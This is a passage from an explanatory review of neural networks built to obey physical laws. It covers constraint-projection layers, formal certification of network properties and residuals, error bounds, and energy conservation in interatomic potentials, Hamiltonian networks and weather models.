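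Πnet uses a refined version of this procedure, the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which converges to the nearest allowed point. It splits the constraints into a set of linear equations and a set of simpler limits, each easy to project onto. For example, it introduces a new variable w to turn the inequality 2y₁ + y₂ ≤ 15 into the equation w = 2y₁ + y₂ and the limit w ≤ 15. The output always comes from the step that enforces the equations, so the equations hold no matter how early the algorithm stops, but the inequalities may still be slightly violated, as in the pipe example.

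Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on optimisation problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. In the vast majority of cases, it found a solution with constraint violations below 0.001 and an objective value within 5% of the optimum. An older method, DC3, calculates some outputs from the equations and then takes small steps to reduce violations of the inequalities. On the large problems, DC3 left errors that they call unacceptable. Πnet requires convex constraints, so it can't enforce many physical laws.

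### Nonlinear laws

A nonlinear equation usually defines a set that is not convex, and projecting a prediction onto that set can increase its error even if the law is true. Suppose an object moves along a line with known kinetic energy, so that its velocity v satisfies v² = 1 in suitable units and is either 1 or −1. If the true velocity is −1 and the raw prediction is 0.1, projection changes the prediction to 1, the nearest allowed value, and the error rises from 1.1 to 2.

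Nonlinear laws also rarely have a formula for the nearest point. KKT-HardNet, the method of Iftakher and colleagues, uses Newton's method to solve the equations that such a point must satisfy, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Each Newton step replaces the equations with linear approximations and solves those. Applied directly to v² = 1, starting from 0.1, Newton's method gives 5.05, 2.62, 1.50, 1.08, 1.003 and 1.000005. It converges very quickly near the solution but can overshoot badly before that. It stops when the residual is below a tolerance.

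In one test, KKT-HardNet satisfied a cubic law to within 0.00000004 on average. But its typical prediction error was 8.7 for outputs that ranged from 1 to 69, compared with 11 for an unconstrained network.

On the full distillation problem, with six laws, the constrained network had a mean squared error of 0.11, compared with 0.00000004 without constraints. Iftakher and colleagues suggest that the simulated data may not satisfy the laws. The cause may be the units, since they call the feed a molar flow but give it in kilograms per hour, then multiply it by mole fractions. When they enforced only the four linear laws, which the data satisfy almost perfectly, the constrained network was about 23% more accurate than the unconstrained one by mean squared error.

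Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, add damping to limit the size of each step. If J is the slope of the law and r its residual, the update for a single variable is

new v = v − J · r/(J² + ε)

With ε = 0.3, the value they used in their experiment, starting at 0.1 gives 0.68, 1.02 and then 1.0015, without the jump to 5.05. They prove that the violation shrinks towards zero under certain conditions, one of which is that the squared residual has a nonzero slope wherever the law is violated. The law v² = 1 breaks this condition at v = 0, where J is zero, so the method never moves if it starts there.

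Their experiment was to steer a simulated vehicle around an obstacle, a problem with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. After 500 steps, HardNet++ violated the equations of motion by 0.0013 on average and by 0.058 at worst. DC3 satisfied these equations exactly because it calculates the outputs from them, but its worst violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.066, compared with 0.006 for HardNet++. The objective value, where lower is better, averaged 1.4% above the optimum for HardNet++ and 13.6% above it for DC3.

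*DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) handles large numbers of nonlinear inequalities by turning each condition g ≤ 0 into an equation, g + s² = 0. Since s² cannot be negative, any solution of the equation also satisfies the inequality. For example, if consecutive points on a path may be at most 1 metre apart and two are 0.84 metres apart, then s² = 0.16. The network predicts s along with the path, so constraints that already hold need little correction. Training first uses penalties to bring the predictions close to the allowed set, then switches on the projection that corrects them.

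Wang and colleagues used DiffSlack to plan 40-point car paths subject to 200 inequalities on collisions, turning and spacing. It produced a collision-free path in 93.8% of 20,000 test scenes, compared with 72.7% for a network trained with penalties. A conventional search succeeded in 98.8% but took about 12 seconds per scene. Some of DiffSlack's failures resemble the velocity example. If the raw path goes through a cluster of obstacles with no usable gap, small corrections cannot move it to a different route.

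### Differential equations

A differential equation constrains the slope of a curve, which a correction at a single point does not control. Golder and colleagues designed DAE-HardNet for these equations and for systems that combine them with algebraic ones. The projection layer treats each derivative as an extra output d, and ties it to the curve with an approximation such as

y(t) = y(t + Δ) − Δ · d

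For example, if the law is dy/dt = −y and the network gives y = 2 with a slope of −1.5, a step of Δ = 0.1 leads to 1.85. The layer then solves d = −y and y = 1.85 − 0.1d, which gives y = 2.06 and d = −2.06. These values satisfy the law exactly. But if we apply the same correction at neighbouring times, the corrected curve has a slope of about −1.7 rather than −2.06, so the curve still violates the law.

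Training adds a penalty for the difference between d and the actual slope, so this part of the method is a soft constraint. The mean squared difference on test data was 0.0003 with 500 data points, but 6.1 with 100. The reported violation of the law was about 0.000001 in both cases because it was calculated from d rather than the actual slope. Golder and colleagues also suggest removing the layer after training if its corrections have become tiny, which makes predictions faster but removes the guarantee.

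The table compares the methods' guarantees and costs.

| Method | Constraints | How closely they hold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projection | Linear equations | Exactly, apart from rounding | One matrix calculation per prediction |
| Projection of totals | Sums of u or u² over a grid | Exactly on the grid, apart from rounding | Training takes 6.5 times as long in one dimension and 33 times in two |
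| Πnet | Convex | Equations exactly, inequalities only on convergence | Repeated projections, slightly slower than DC3 |
| KKT-HardNet | Nonlinear | To a tolerance of about 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁵ for the pooling problem | Up to 30 Newton steps per prediction, or 100 for pooling |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear | Only on convergence, under conditions | 500 steps per prediction in the vehicle test |
| DiffSlack | Nonlinear inequalities | To 10⁻³, if it converges within 50 steps | 0.098 seconds per path, against 0.0002 for a network without correction |
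| DAE-HardNet | Differential and algebraic equations | To about 10⁻⁶ in most tests, for d rather than the actual slope | Slower training, with projection the slowest part |

### What universal approximation promises

Ordinary neural networks are universal approximators. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any error above zero, some sufficiently large network stays within that error everywhere in the region. By the inequality proved above, a constraint layer that projects exactly onto a convex set preserves this ability when the target function always satisfies the constraints. If the raw network stays within 0.01 of such a target, the projected network does too.

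The result shows only that a suitable network exists. Training may not find it, and a finite dataset may not be enough to identify it. The result also assumes that the target obeys the law. With the leaking pipe, the true flows add up to 9.8, so every prediction that adds up to 10 has an error of at least 0.2/√2, or about 0.14, however large the network is. The argument doesn't cover nonlinear methods that stop before they converge.

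The layer can make training harder. Suppose an outlet's flow must be non-negative, the true flow is 2, and the raw prediction is −3. The layer returns 0. It would also return 0 for −2.9, so a small change to the network doesn't change the loss, and training has no gradient to follow. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) avoids this with a layer that sends different raw outputs to different allowed points. It shrinks every raw output towards a fixed point inside the convex set of allowed points, so the result is always strictly inside the set.

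Schneider and Kuhn prove that networks with this layer are still universal approximators under the constraints. But these networks can only approach values on the boundary of the set. For example, if a closed valve makes the flow exactly zero, the network can predict a very small flow but never zero.

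## Can a trained network be proved to obey a law everywhere?

A network trained with a penalty can satisfy a law at every tested input and still break it at inputs in between. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that predicts how a contaminant spreads through groundwater. Its largest squared residual was 0.0011 when computed at 10,000 random points and 21.09 when computed at a million points.

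If a network obeys the law at a million random points, we can be 95% confident that it violates the law in less than about three millionths of the input region, but those violations could be any size. *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses random points to prove a limit on the average squared residual that holds with high probability, but the proof has to assume that the residual stays below some ceiling.

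Ruling out violations everywhere requires a proof about the function the network computes. This proof can be done after training, regardless of how the network was trained.

### A network with two neurons

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and searches the region for an input that violates the property. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the property holds throughout the region. Some verifiers solve this problem exactly, while others calculate bounds on the network's outputs.

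Suppose a network predicts the flow f through a valve from the valve's opening x, which lies between 0 and 3:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(x − 1) − 2 · ReLU(x − 2)

ReLU(y) equals y when y is positive and 0 otherwise. The law is that opening the valve further never reduces the flow. Let z₁ be 1 when the first neuron is on (x above 1) and 0 when it is off, and define z₂ the same way for the second neuron (x above 2). The slope of f is then 3z₁ − 2z₂.

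An exact solver considers the combinations of on and off:

| z₁ | z₂ | Openings that allow it | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | none | −2 |

The slope could be negative only if x were both below 1 and above 2, so the law holds throughout the region. A satisfiability solver treats each neuron as a pair of if-then rules, while a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, uses inequalities. For the first neuron, the inequalities are x − 1 ≤ 2z₁ and x − 1 ≥ −(1 − z₁), which force x ≤ 1 when z₁ = 0 and x ≥ 1 when z₁ = 1. The program then minimises the slope.

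With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. Solvers can discard many at once, but the problem is NP-hard in general (*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, 2026), so no known method is fast in every case.

Bound propagation avoids checking each combination by passing ranges through the network, as in interval arithmetic. Over the whole region, either neuron may be on or off, so the slope lies in [0, 3] − [0, 2] = [−2, 3], which doesn't settle the question. Branching settles it by splitting the region at x = 1.5. For x up to 1.5, the second neuron is always off, so the slope lies in [0, 3]. For x from 1.5 upward, the first neuron is always on, so the slope lies in [1, 3].

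CROWN, a widely used family of verifiers, gets tighter bounds by enclosing each neuron between straight lines. Suppose the flow must also never exceed 4. The first neuron's output is at most 2 and the second's is at least 0, so plain ranges give only f ≤ 6. But between 0 and 3, ReLU(x − 1) is never above the line 2x/3, and ReLU(x − 2) is never below the line x − 2. Therefore

f ≤ 3 · (2x/3) − 2 · (x − 2) = 4

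The terms in x cancel because the lines, unlike the ranges, keep track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same input.

### Networks that must never decrease

Early proofs about networks concerned safety and robustness (small changes to an input do not change the output much). By 2020, researchers were also proving rules like the valve's. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) applied the mixed-integer method to social and medical predictions. One rule was that a person's predicted risk of reoffending must not fall as the number of earlier convictions rises. They trained a network with a penalty on slopes of the wrong sign, then ran the solver. If the proof failed, they made the penalty ten times larger and trained again.

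A proof took less than four seconds for a network with 100 neurons in the first of its two layers. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical at around 1,000 whole-number unknowns, although a solver can stop early once it has shown that the smallest slope is not negative. For deeper networks, they split the layers into pairs and required every pair to be increasing. This is stricter than necessary, since applying one decreasing function after another also gives an increasing function.

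The proofs did not reduce accuracy. On the reoffending data, the certified network was right 68.8% of the time. A network of the same size that was guaranteed to obey the rule because its weights could not be negative was right 67.3% of the time.

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, used a satisfiability solver on similar rules, such as the rule that a car's fuel economy must not rise with its weight. Ordinary networks often broke these rules. In the car data, up to half of the points had a counterexample, a second input that differed only in the relevant quantity but for which the two predictions were in the wrong order.

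Sivaraman and colleagues' method can correct such a network without retraining it. Suppose the network predicts a price of $300,000 for a house with three rooms and $280,000 for the same house with four. For the four-room house, the solver finds the highest prediction for any smaller number of rooms, which is $300,000, and returns that instead. They prove that the corrected predictions always obey the rule, so this is a hard constraint. Each correction took a few seconds because one of the two inputs is fixed, while searching for the worst pair anywhere in the region took 48 minutes.

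They also added counterexamples to the training data. This removed an average of 62% of the counterexamples on test data and lowered the error on house prices, but it didn't guarantee the rule without the correction.

### Certifying a differential equation

A physics-informed network is harder to certify because its residual contains derivatives. For Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, the residual is

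∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) · ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the network's output. Eiras and colleagues extended CROWN to cover this. The chain rule expresses each derivative through the network's layers, so their method, ∂-CROWN, can enclose the derivatives between linear bounds as well. It then bounds the products in the equation and combines everything into one range for the residual.

The first range is usually far too wide. The program therefore picks the rectangle of space and time where the proved bounds are furthest from the sampled values, cuts it into four and bounds each piece again. Eiras and colleagues allowed two million such splits for each residual. They certified four networks on a laptop:

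| Equation | Hidden layers × neurons | Largest squared residual in 10,000 samples | In a million samples | Proved upper bound | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger (quantum mechanics) | 5 × 100 | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn (separation of alloys) | 6 × 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption (groundwater) | 7 × 40 | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

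The true maximum lies between the last sampled value and the proved bound. For Burgers' equation, these differ by a factor of almost six. For the groundwater network they nearly agree, but both are large, so the network satisfies its equation badly somewhere despite having a certificate.

The proofs also took far longer than training, which needed 13 to 24 minutes for the first three networks. A conventional solver takes about a minute for the groundwater problem, so it could produce about 40,000 solutions in 28 days. Such a proof makes sense only for a network that people will use very often.

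Small problems are much easier. In a tutorial example in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a network with one input had a root-mean-square residual of about 0.019 at its 50 training points. Interval arithmetic over 10,000 short intervals proved that the residual never exceeds 0.077.

### Larger models

Verifiers now handle many more kinds of network. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a general tool that covers networks for graphs and video, and offers probabilistic guarantees where a full proof would take too much computation.

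For physical laws, the largest step in size came from *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026). A neural operator takes a whole function as input, such as the forces along a beam, and returns another function, such as the beam's shape. In practice it receives the input's values only at grid points, and earlier verifiers checked only those values. Hsiang and colleagues give an example of two inputs that agree at all eight points of a grid but differ between those points. The exact outputs differ by 0.1 everywhere, but a verifier on that grid can't detect the difference.

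Their method bounds the output at every position, including the error from replacing integrals with sums. On a data-centre GPU, it certified the residuals of two one-dimensional problems in under 40 seconds each and the residual of Burgers' equation in about six minutes. These times are only loosely comparable with the 3.2 days above, because the networks and hardware differ. For Burgers' equation, Hsiang and colleagues report only a bound of 0.27 on the root-mean-square residual, so the violation could be larger in a small area.

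Hsiang and colleagues then applied the method to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. In 3.64 hours, they proved that one six-hour forecast nowhere exceeds 47.24°C in California. The highest value at the sampled points was 47.19°C, so the bound is tight. But the result doesn't show that the model obeys a law of physics. The model has no single known equation from which to compute a residual, and they leave conservation laws to future work. They also certified only one input, because the bounds for a range of inputs become exponentially looser as layers are added.

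### From a small residual to a small error

A proved residual bound limits how badly the network violates its equation. How far its output can then be from the true solution depends on the equation. Take y′ = −y, and suppose the network starts from the exact value and its residual never exceeds ε in size. Let d be the network's output minus the true solution and r the residual. Subtracting the two equations gives

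d′ = −d + r

In the worst case, the residual is a constant ε and the error is d = ε(1 − e⁻ᵗ). The error always stays below ε because the equation makes earlier errors decay.

For y′ = y, the same step gives d′ = d + r, and the error can reach ε(eᵗ − 1). At t = 10 this is about 22,000ε, so a residual of 0.001 allows an error of about 22, compared with less than 0.001 for decay.

Whether that is acceptable also depends on the size of the solution. If y starts at 1, growth takes it to about 22,000, so an error of 22 is only 0.1%. Decay takes it to 0.000045, so an error of 0.001 would be 22 times the true value. If y starts at 0, it should stay at 0 under both equations, but a network for the growth equation could still predict 22.

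Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derived an early error bound of this kind for networks that solve ordinary differential equations. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, give a general form:

error ≤ C · (proved bound on the residual)

Here C is a stability constant, which mathematicians have to derive for each equation, and the residual includes any mismatch with the boundary or initial conditions. For Poisson's equation, −u″ = a, on an interval of length 1 with u fixed at both ends, C is 1/8, and the error bound is the boundary error plus 1/8 of the equation's residual. The table compares the proved bounds with the errors measured against exact solutions.

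| Problem | Proved residual bound | Proved error bound | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson in two dimensions (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 0.032 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
| Poisson in one dimension (Hsiang and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| Poisson in two dimensions (Hsiang and colleagues) | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.0049 |
| Helmholtz (Hsiang and colleagues) | 0.28 | 18 | 0.0007 |

The Helmholtz equation describes waves, and this version is close to resonance, where a small push at the right frequency produces a large response. The stability constant has to allow for a residual at exactly that frequency. The resulting bound is proved correct, but it is about 26,000 times the measured error, so it is useless as a measure of accuracy.

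A large residual doesn't always mean a large error either. The squared residual of Eiras and colleagues' Allen–Cahn network exceeds 10 somewhere in its domain, but they report an average error of 0.008.

Mukherjee and colleagues obtained useful bounds for several other equations. For the heat, wave and elasticity equations and a milder Allen–Cahn problem, their best bounds were less than twice the error measured against a reference solution. Most of these networks were simple, with only the last layer trained. The bounds were weaker for the Van der Pol equation, which describes an oscillator. As the equation became stiffer, the bound for one variable rose from 0.017 to 0.23, while the measured error stayed below 0.0013.

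In *Learn and Verify*, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) avoid the stability constant by training two extra networks, one meant to stay above the true solution and one below it. For an equation u′ = F(t, u), the upper curve must start at or above the true initial value, and its slope must always be at least F evaluated on the curve. The lower curve must meet the same conditions with the inequalities reversed. If interval arithmetic confirms the conditions for both curves, a true solution lies between them.

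The proof took seconds for a standard model of population growth. When each curve could deviate from the approximate solution by at most 0.016, 98% to 100% of attempts succeeded by the end of training. At most a quarter succeeded when the limit was 0.0078, and none did when it was 0.0039. Tanaka and Yatabe also proved that the solution of u′ = t² + u², starting from zero, becomes infinite between t = 1.9375 and t = 2.005.

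Some uses don't require an accurate solution. Engineers prove that a system is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls along every path the system takes. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, shows that a bound on one side of the residual can be enough to make the network itself a valid Lyapunov function. Engineers can then use the network to prove stability even if it differs from the exact solution of the equation used to train it.

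### What the proof covers

Every such proof applies only to the equation as stated. If the real soil absorbs more of the contaminant than the equation assumes, a certificate for the groundwater network is still correct about the equation but doesn't apply to that soil. A misprint can also mislead readers about what was proved. Eiras and colleagues' text, probably by mistake, sets the concentration at one end of the soil to 0, while their certificate bounds its distance from 1.

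The proof also applies to one version of the network, usually one that calculates with exact real numbers. Tanaka and Yatabe round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so rounding during the check cannot invalidate their result. Hsiang and colleagues have not yet accounted for rounding. Even a check with careful rounding may not cover the deployed network, which can round differently. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which rounding errors broke guarantees proved for real numbers. They also warn that converting a network into the verifier's format can change its behavior, such as how it treats the edges of an image.

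TorchLean defines the network once in Lean and uses that definition to run it, differentiate it and check certificates. Other programs can search for bounds, including residual bounds for physics-informed networks, and Lean then checks them. The proof does not cover the fast GPU routines that run large networks.

Finally, the proof holds only for the stated inputs. The valve network's output never exceeds 4 for openings from 0 to 3, but at x = 4 it predicts 3 · 3 − 2 · 2 = 5. A program that uses the network should therefore check each input and switch to another method if the input is outside the proven region. For a physics-informed network, the region is a range of positions and times, so a proof up to t = 1 does not cover t = 1.5.

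The equation can sometimes extend the guarantee past the final time. In the population model of Tanaka and Yatabe, the population grows when it is below a capacity of 2 and shrinks when it is above. If the proved bounds at the final time are 1.9 and 2.1, the population must stay within that range afterwards, so the network doesn't need to calculate anything further.

A guarantee is harder to obtain when a model's output becomes its next input. Hsiang and colleagues ran a neural operator for 25 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, and proved bounds on the residual at each step. The residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 between steps 9 and 11 as sharp features appeared in the predicted field. The bounds remained narrow throughout, so the jump was a failure of the model, not the verifier.

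## Does enforcing conservation laws keep long simulations reliable?

A simulation makes thousands or millions of predictions in a row, each starting from the one before. Molecular simulations usually advance about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) per step, so one nanosecond takes a million steps. A weather model that predicts six hours ahead needs about 14,600 steps to cover ten years. If each step wrongly added 0.001 degrees to the global temperature, the error would be too small to notice in any single forecast, but after ten years the planet would be almost 15 degrees too warm. Random errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel. Both kinds of error can also push a model into states unlike its training data, where its predictions get worse.

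Enforcing a conservation law stops errors from building up in one total, such as energy or the mass of air, but the rest of the state can still drift.

### How a small force error adds energy

Consider the force k(−y, x) on a particle at the point (x, y). At distance r from the origin it has strength kr and points anticlockwise along the circle. A particle that goes round once in that direction travels 2πr, so the force does work

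kr · 2πr = 2πkr²

The particle has gained energy when it returns to its starting point, and it gains more with every further circuit. A force computed as the negative gradient of an energy V cannot add energy this way, because the work it does between two points is V(start) − V(end), which is zero when the points are the same.

Now suppose the true force is a spring that pulls the particle towards the origin with strength sr, and a learned model adds the swirling force with k = 0.01s. The predicted force is wrong by 1% everywhere. A particle on a circular orbit has energy sr², so it gains a fraction 2πk/s of its energy, or about 6%, on each circuit. After 100 circuits, it has more than 500 times its initial energy.

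Another model might make the spring 1% too stiff. Its force error is just as large, but its force is still the gradient of an energy, and conserving that energy prevents the runaway. After 100 circuits, the particle's true energy is within 0.01% of the correct value, but the particle is half a circuit ahead of where it should be.

A model can conserve energy perfectly without having learned anything. A model that returns its input unchanged conserves energy, mass and every other total for any number of steps, because nothing in the simulation changes. A force model that assigns the same energy to every arrangement of atoms predicts no forces, so the atoms drift through one another while their total energy stays constant.

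### Forces between atoms

Calculating the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics is slow, so chemists train neural networks to approximate the results. Many of these networks predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and differentiate it to get the forces. Others predict the forces directly, which is faster. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) estimates that differentiating typically takes two to three times as much computation as direct prediction.

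They trained one network design, PET, both ways on data for liquid water. The direct version had about 30% larger force errors. But according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), direct models sometimes have lower reported errors, perhaps because they can fit energies and forces separately.

A gradient's matrix of derivatives is symmetric, which in two dimensions means that ∂F_x/∂y = ∂F_y/∂x. For the swirling force, these derivatives are −k and k. Bigi and colleagues therefore measured how far a force is from being a gradient by dividing the size of the matrix's antisymmetric part by the size of the whole matrix. This ratio is 0 for a gradient, 1 for the pure swirl and about 0.01 for the spring with 1% swirl. It was 0.004 for the direct PET model and 0.015 for ORB, a general-purpose direct model not trained on this water data.

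These small values were enough to ruin simulations that should have conserved energy. The direct PET model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a thousand femtoseconds), and ORB heated it about ten times as fast. At PET's rate, water at room temperature would reach its boiling point in about ten picoseconds. When forces were computed from the energy gradient, the temperature only fluctuated around its starting value.

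Many simulations instead run at constant temperature, using an algorithm called a thermostat to adjust the atoms' velocities. A thermostat can remove the extra heat, but a strong one that acts on each atom separately slowed diffusion about fivefold. A global thermostat, which rescales all the velocities together, disturbs the motion less. Bigi and colleagues used one to simulate water at a target of 300 K, and the table shows how far the average temperatures were from that target.

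| Forces | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, energy gradient | +0.1 K | −0.4 K | +1.0 K |
| PET, direct | +0.3 K | −4.4 K | +9.9 K |
| ORB, direct | +1.0 K | +36 K | −70 K |
| PET, direct with gradient forces every eighth step | 0.0 K | −0.1 K | +0.1 K |

In equilibrium, hydrogen and oxygen should have the same temperature. With ORB, the average temperature was almost right, but hydrogen and oxygen differed by more than 100 degrees. Bigi and colleagues also tried rescaling the velocities to keep the total energy constant. This reduced the runaway heating but left large errors in the simulation. Holding the total energy constant is therefore not equivalent to using forces that conserve energy by construction.

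The last row of the table shows their hybrid remedy. One network predicts forces both directly and as gradients of its energy. The simulation uses the direct forces at most steps and corrects them with gradient forces every eighth step. If gradient forces take twice as much computation as direct ones, this should add 12.5% to the computation of a purely direct run. In practice it added about 20%, and the results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-conserving simulation. The same idea speeds up training, where a network can first be trained on direct forces and then fine-tuned to produce forces from its energy.

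*MatCalc*, a newer benchmark by Liu, Thakur and colleagues (2026), found the same split between uses. The energy drifted by 4.5 meV per atom per picosecond with direct forces and by less than 0.0001 with gradient forces. In a solid, 4.5 meV per atom corresponds to a temperature change of about 17 degrees. The error in thermal conductivity, which depends on how the forces change as atoms move, was six times as large with direct forces. But both kinds of model were equally good at finding a crystal's stable structure, which requires no long simulation.

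Direct models therefore have uses. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a direct model that relaxed structures better than a leading energy-conserving one, and cites analyses in which accurate direct models remained usable for simulating motion. Bigi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models become more accurate. But the spring example shows why a small error may still matter in a long run, and longer simulations need smaller errors.

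Computing forces as the gradient of the predicted energy doesn't guarantee conservation if that energy is not smooth. Some models consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours, such as 20. When one atom replaces another on that list, the predicted energy can jump, but the forces don't account for the jump because the gradient on either side doesn't include it. *Orb-v3* (2025) reports that only its variant with gradient forces and no limit on neighbours strictly conserves energy. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) reports simulations in which a gradient model with an ordinary neighbour list failed to conserve energy, and a smooth version of the list fixed the problem.

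Some tests of energy conservation check only whether a model's predicted forces match its predicted energy. *MLIP Arena* (2025) compares the forces on a pair of atoms with the slope of the predicted energy. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* describes a similar test on two artificial models with identical forces, and only the model whose energy matches its forces passes. Yet identical forces produce identical motion, and a force along the line between two atoms that depends only on their distance is always the gradient of some energy. Running a simulation at constant energy, or measuring the work done around a closed loop, tests the forces themselves.

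In constant-energy simulations, the evidence that conservation prevents failure is strong. Simulations overheat when the same network design, trained on the same data, doesn't conserve energy, and supplying gradient forces at every eighth step stops the overheating. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, also found that test error predicted accuracy on physical properties better among models that passed an energy-conservation test. But a model can conserve energy and still get the chemistry wrong. In MatCalc's benchmark, the models trained on energies calculated with mixed settings had errors of 3 to 6 eV in how strongly molecules containing oxygen bind to metals, which is comparable to the strength of a chemical bond. These models include versions of MACE, which derives its forces from an energy and so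 conserves it.

### Hamiltonian neural networks

In classical mechanics, a function H of the positions q and momenta p, called the Hamiltonian, determines how a system moves:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For most mechanical systems without friction, H is the energy. It stays constant because its rate of change is

(∂H/∂q) · (∂H/∂p) + (∂H/∂p) · (−∂H/∂q) = 0

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the Hamiltonian H and used its derivatives to predict the motion. For two bodies attracting each other, its energy error was several orders of magnitude smaller than an ordinary network's. They also tested it on measurements of a real pendulum, which lost energy to friction. The network's predictions roughly conserved energy, because it had a conservation law built in that did not hold for this pendulum.

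The network conserves its own learned function, written Ĥ below, rather than the true energy H. Since Ĥ does not change along a predicted path, any change in H must equal the change in the difference between the two functions:

H(end) − H(start) = (H − Ĥ)(end) − (H − Ĥ)(start)

The true energy therefore stays nearly constant only while the path remains in a region where H − Ĥ is nearly constant. Training on motion matches the slopes of the two functions, and a small error in slope can add up to a large change in H − Ĥ over a long distance.

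In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) asked which built-in assumption makes these networks predict well. They tested predictions on simulated pendulums, some with rigid links and some with springs, over 20 times the training length. Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion better than neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly. But when the two types had similar errors in the motion, they violated energy conservation by similar amounts, and the violation grew over time for both. Adding a penalty that pushed a neural ODE towards Hamiltonian structure did not consistently improve long predictions.

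The most important assumption was that forces change velocities, and velocities change positions. An ordinary neural ODE has to learn both relations, while many Hamiltonian networks have the second built in. Gruver and colleagues built it into a neural ODE by fixing dq/dt = v and learning only the acceleration. The modified neural ODE matched the Hamiltonian networks on many systems without conserving energy. Hamiltonian networks still did better on pendulums described by angles, where the energy formula is much simpler than the acceleration formulas and so is easier to learn. On systems with friction, the modified neural ODE fitted well, while a Hamiltonian network with no friction term did not.

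A later comparison seems to contradict this. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, gave a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary one the same data, nearly the same number of parameters and the same time-stepping method. After about 16 pendulum swings, the Hamiltonian network's largest energy error was on average 42 times smaller than the ordinary network's. It had stopped growing before the end of the first swing, while the ordinary network's error kept rising. But the ordinary network had to learn how velocity changes position, so the experiment doesn't test Gruver and colleagues' explanation.

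The bounded error also fits the equation above. A simple pendulum has one position and one momentum, so holding Ĥ constant confines the motion to a closed curve. If Ĥ is accurate near that curve, it stays accurate for the whole simulation. A system with many moving parts can reach a much wider range of states while Ĥ stays constant. In *Frequency-Structured Hamiltonian Neural Network for Multi-Timescale Dynamics* (2026), the energy error of a standard Hamiltonian network grew throughout a simulation of FPUT, a chain of masses joined by nonlinear springs.

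Three bodies attracting one another are even harder to simulate because their motion is chaotic. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* compares five networks on this problem over 2,000 steps, 100 times the training length. The table shows the typical change in true energy as a multiple of its initial value, and how many of the 192 runs ended in infinite or undefined values.

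| Network | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 |
| Ordinary with weak energy penalty | 3.3 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 123 |
| Ordinary with strong energy penalty | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Hamiltonian | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 0 |

Only the Hamiltonian network's energy error stays below 10,000 in every run, so its structure seems to prevent the worst failures. But its typical energy error reaches 710%, so the simulation is still badly wrong. Over 100 steps, the neural ODE and the network with the strong penalty are both more accurate.

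One remedy is to put the known formula for the physical energy into the model instead of learning all of it. Sulskis and Ravi (2026) did this for waves, heat and fluids in *Poisson-GENERIC Neural Operators*, after an earlier model of theirs let a wave's physical energy reach 34 times the correct value. The new model also has a friction term that can turn mechanical energy into heat but not the reverse. It never increased the physical energy in 100-step runs that stayed stable, but some wave simulations still diverged because of the time-stepping method. An unconstrained network given equal training time was more accurate over the first ten steps, though under unfamiliar conditions it lost a quarter of an energy that should have stayed constant.

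### Weather and climate

Weather models based on neural networks learn from decades of past weather and usually predict about six hours at a time. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained one such model, FuXi, with and without conservation laws. In the constrained version, four corrections follow every step:

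- Negative values of quantities such as rainfall become zero.
- An adjustment to humidity keeps the total mass of dry air constant.
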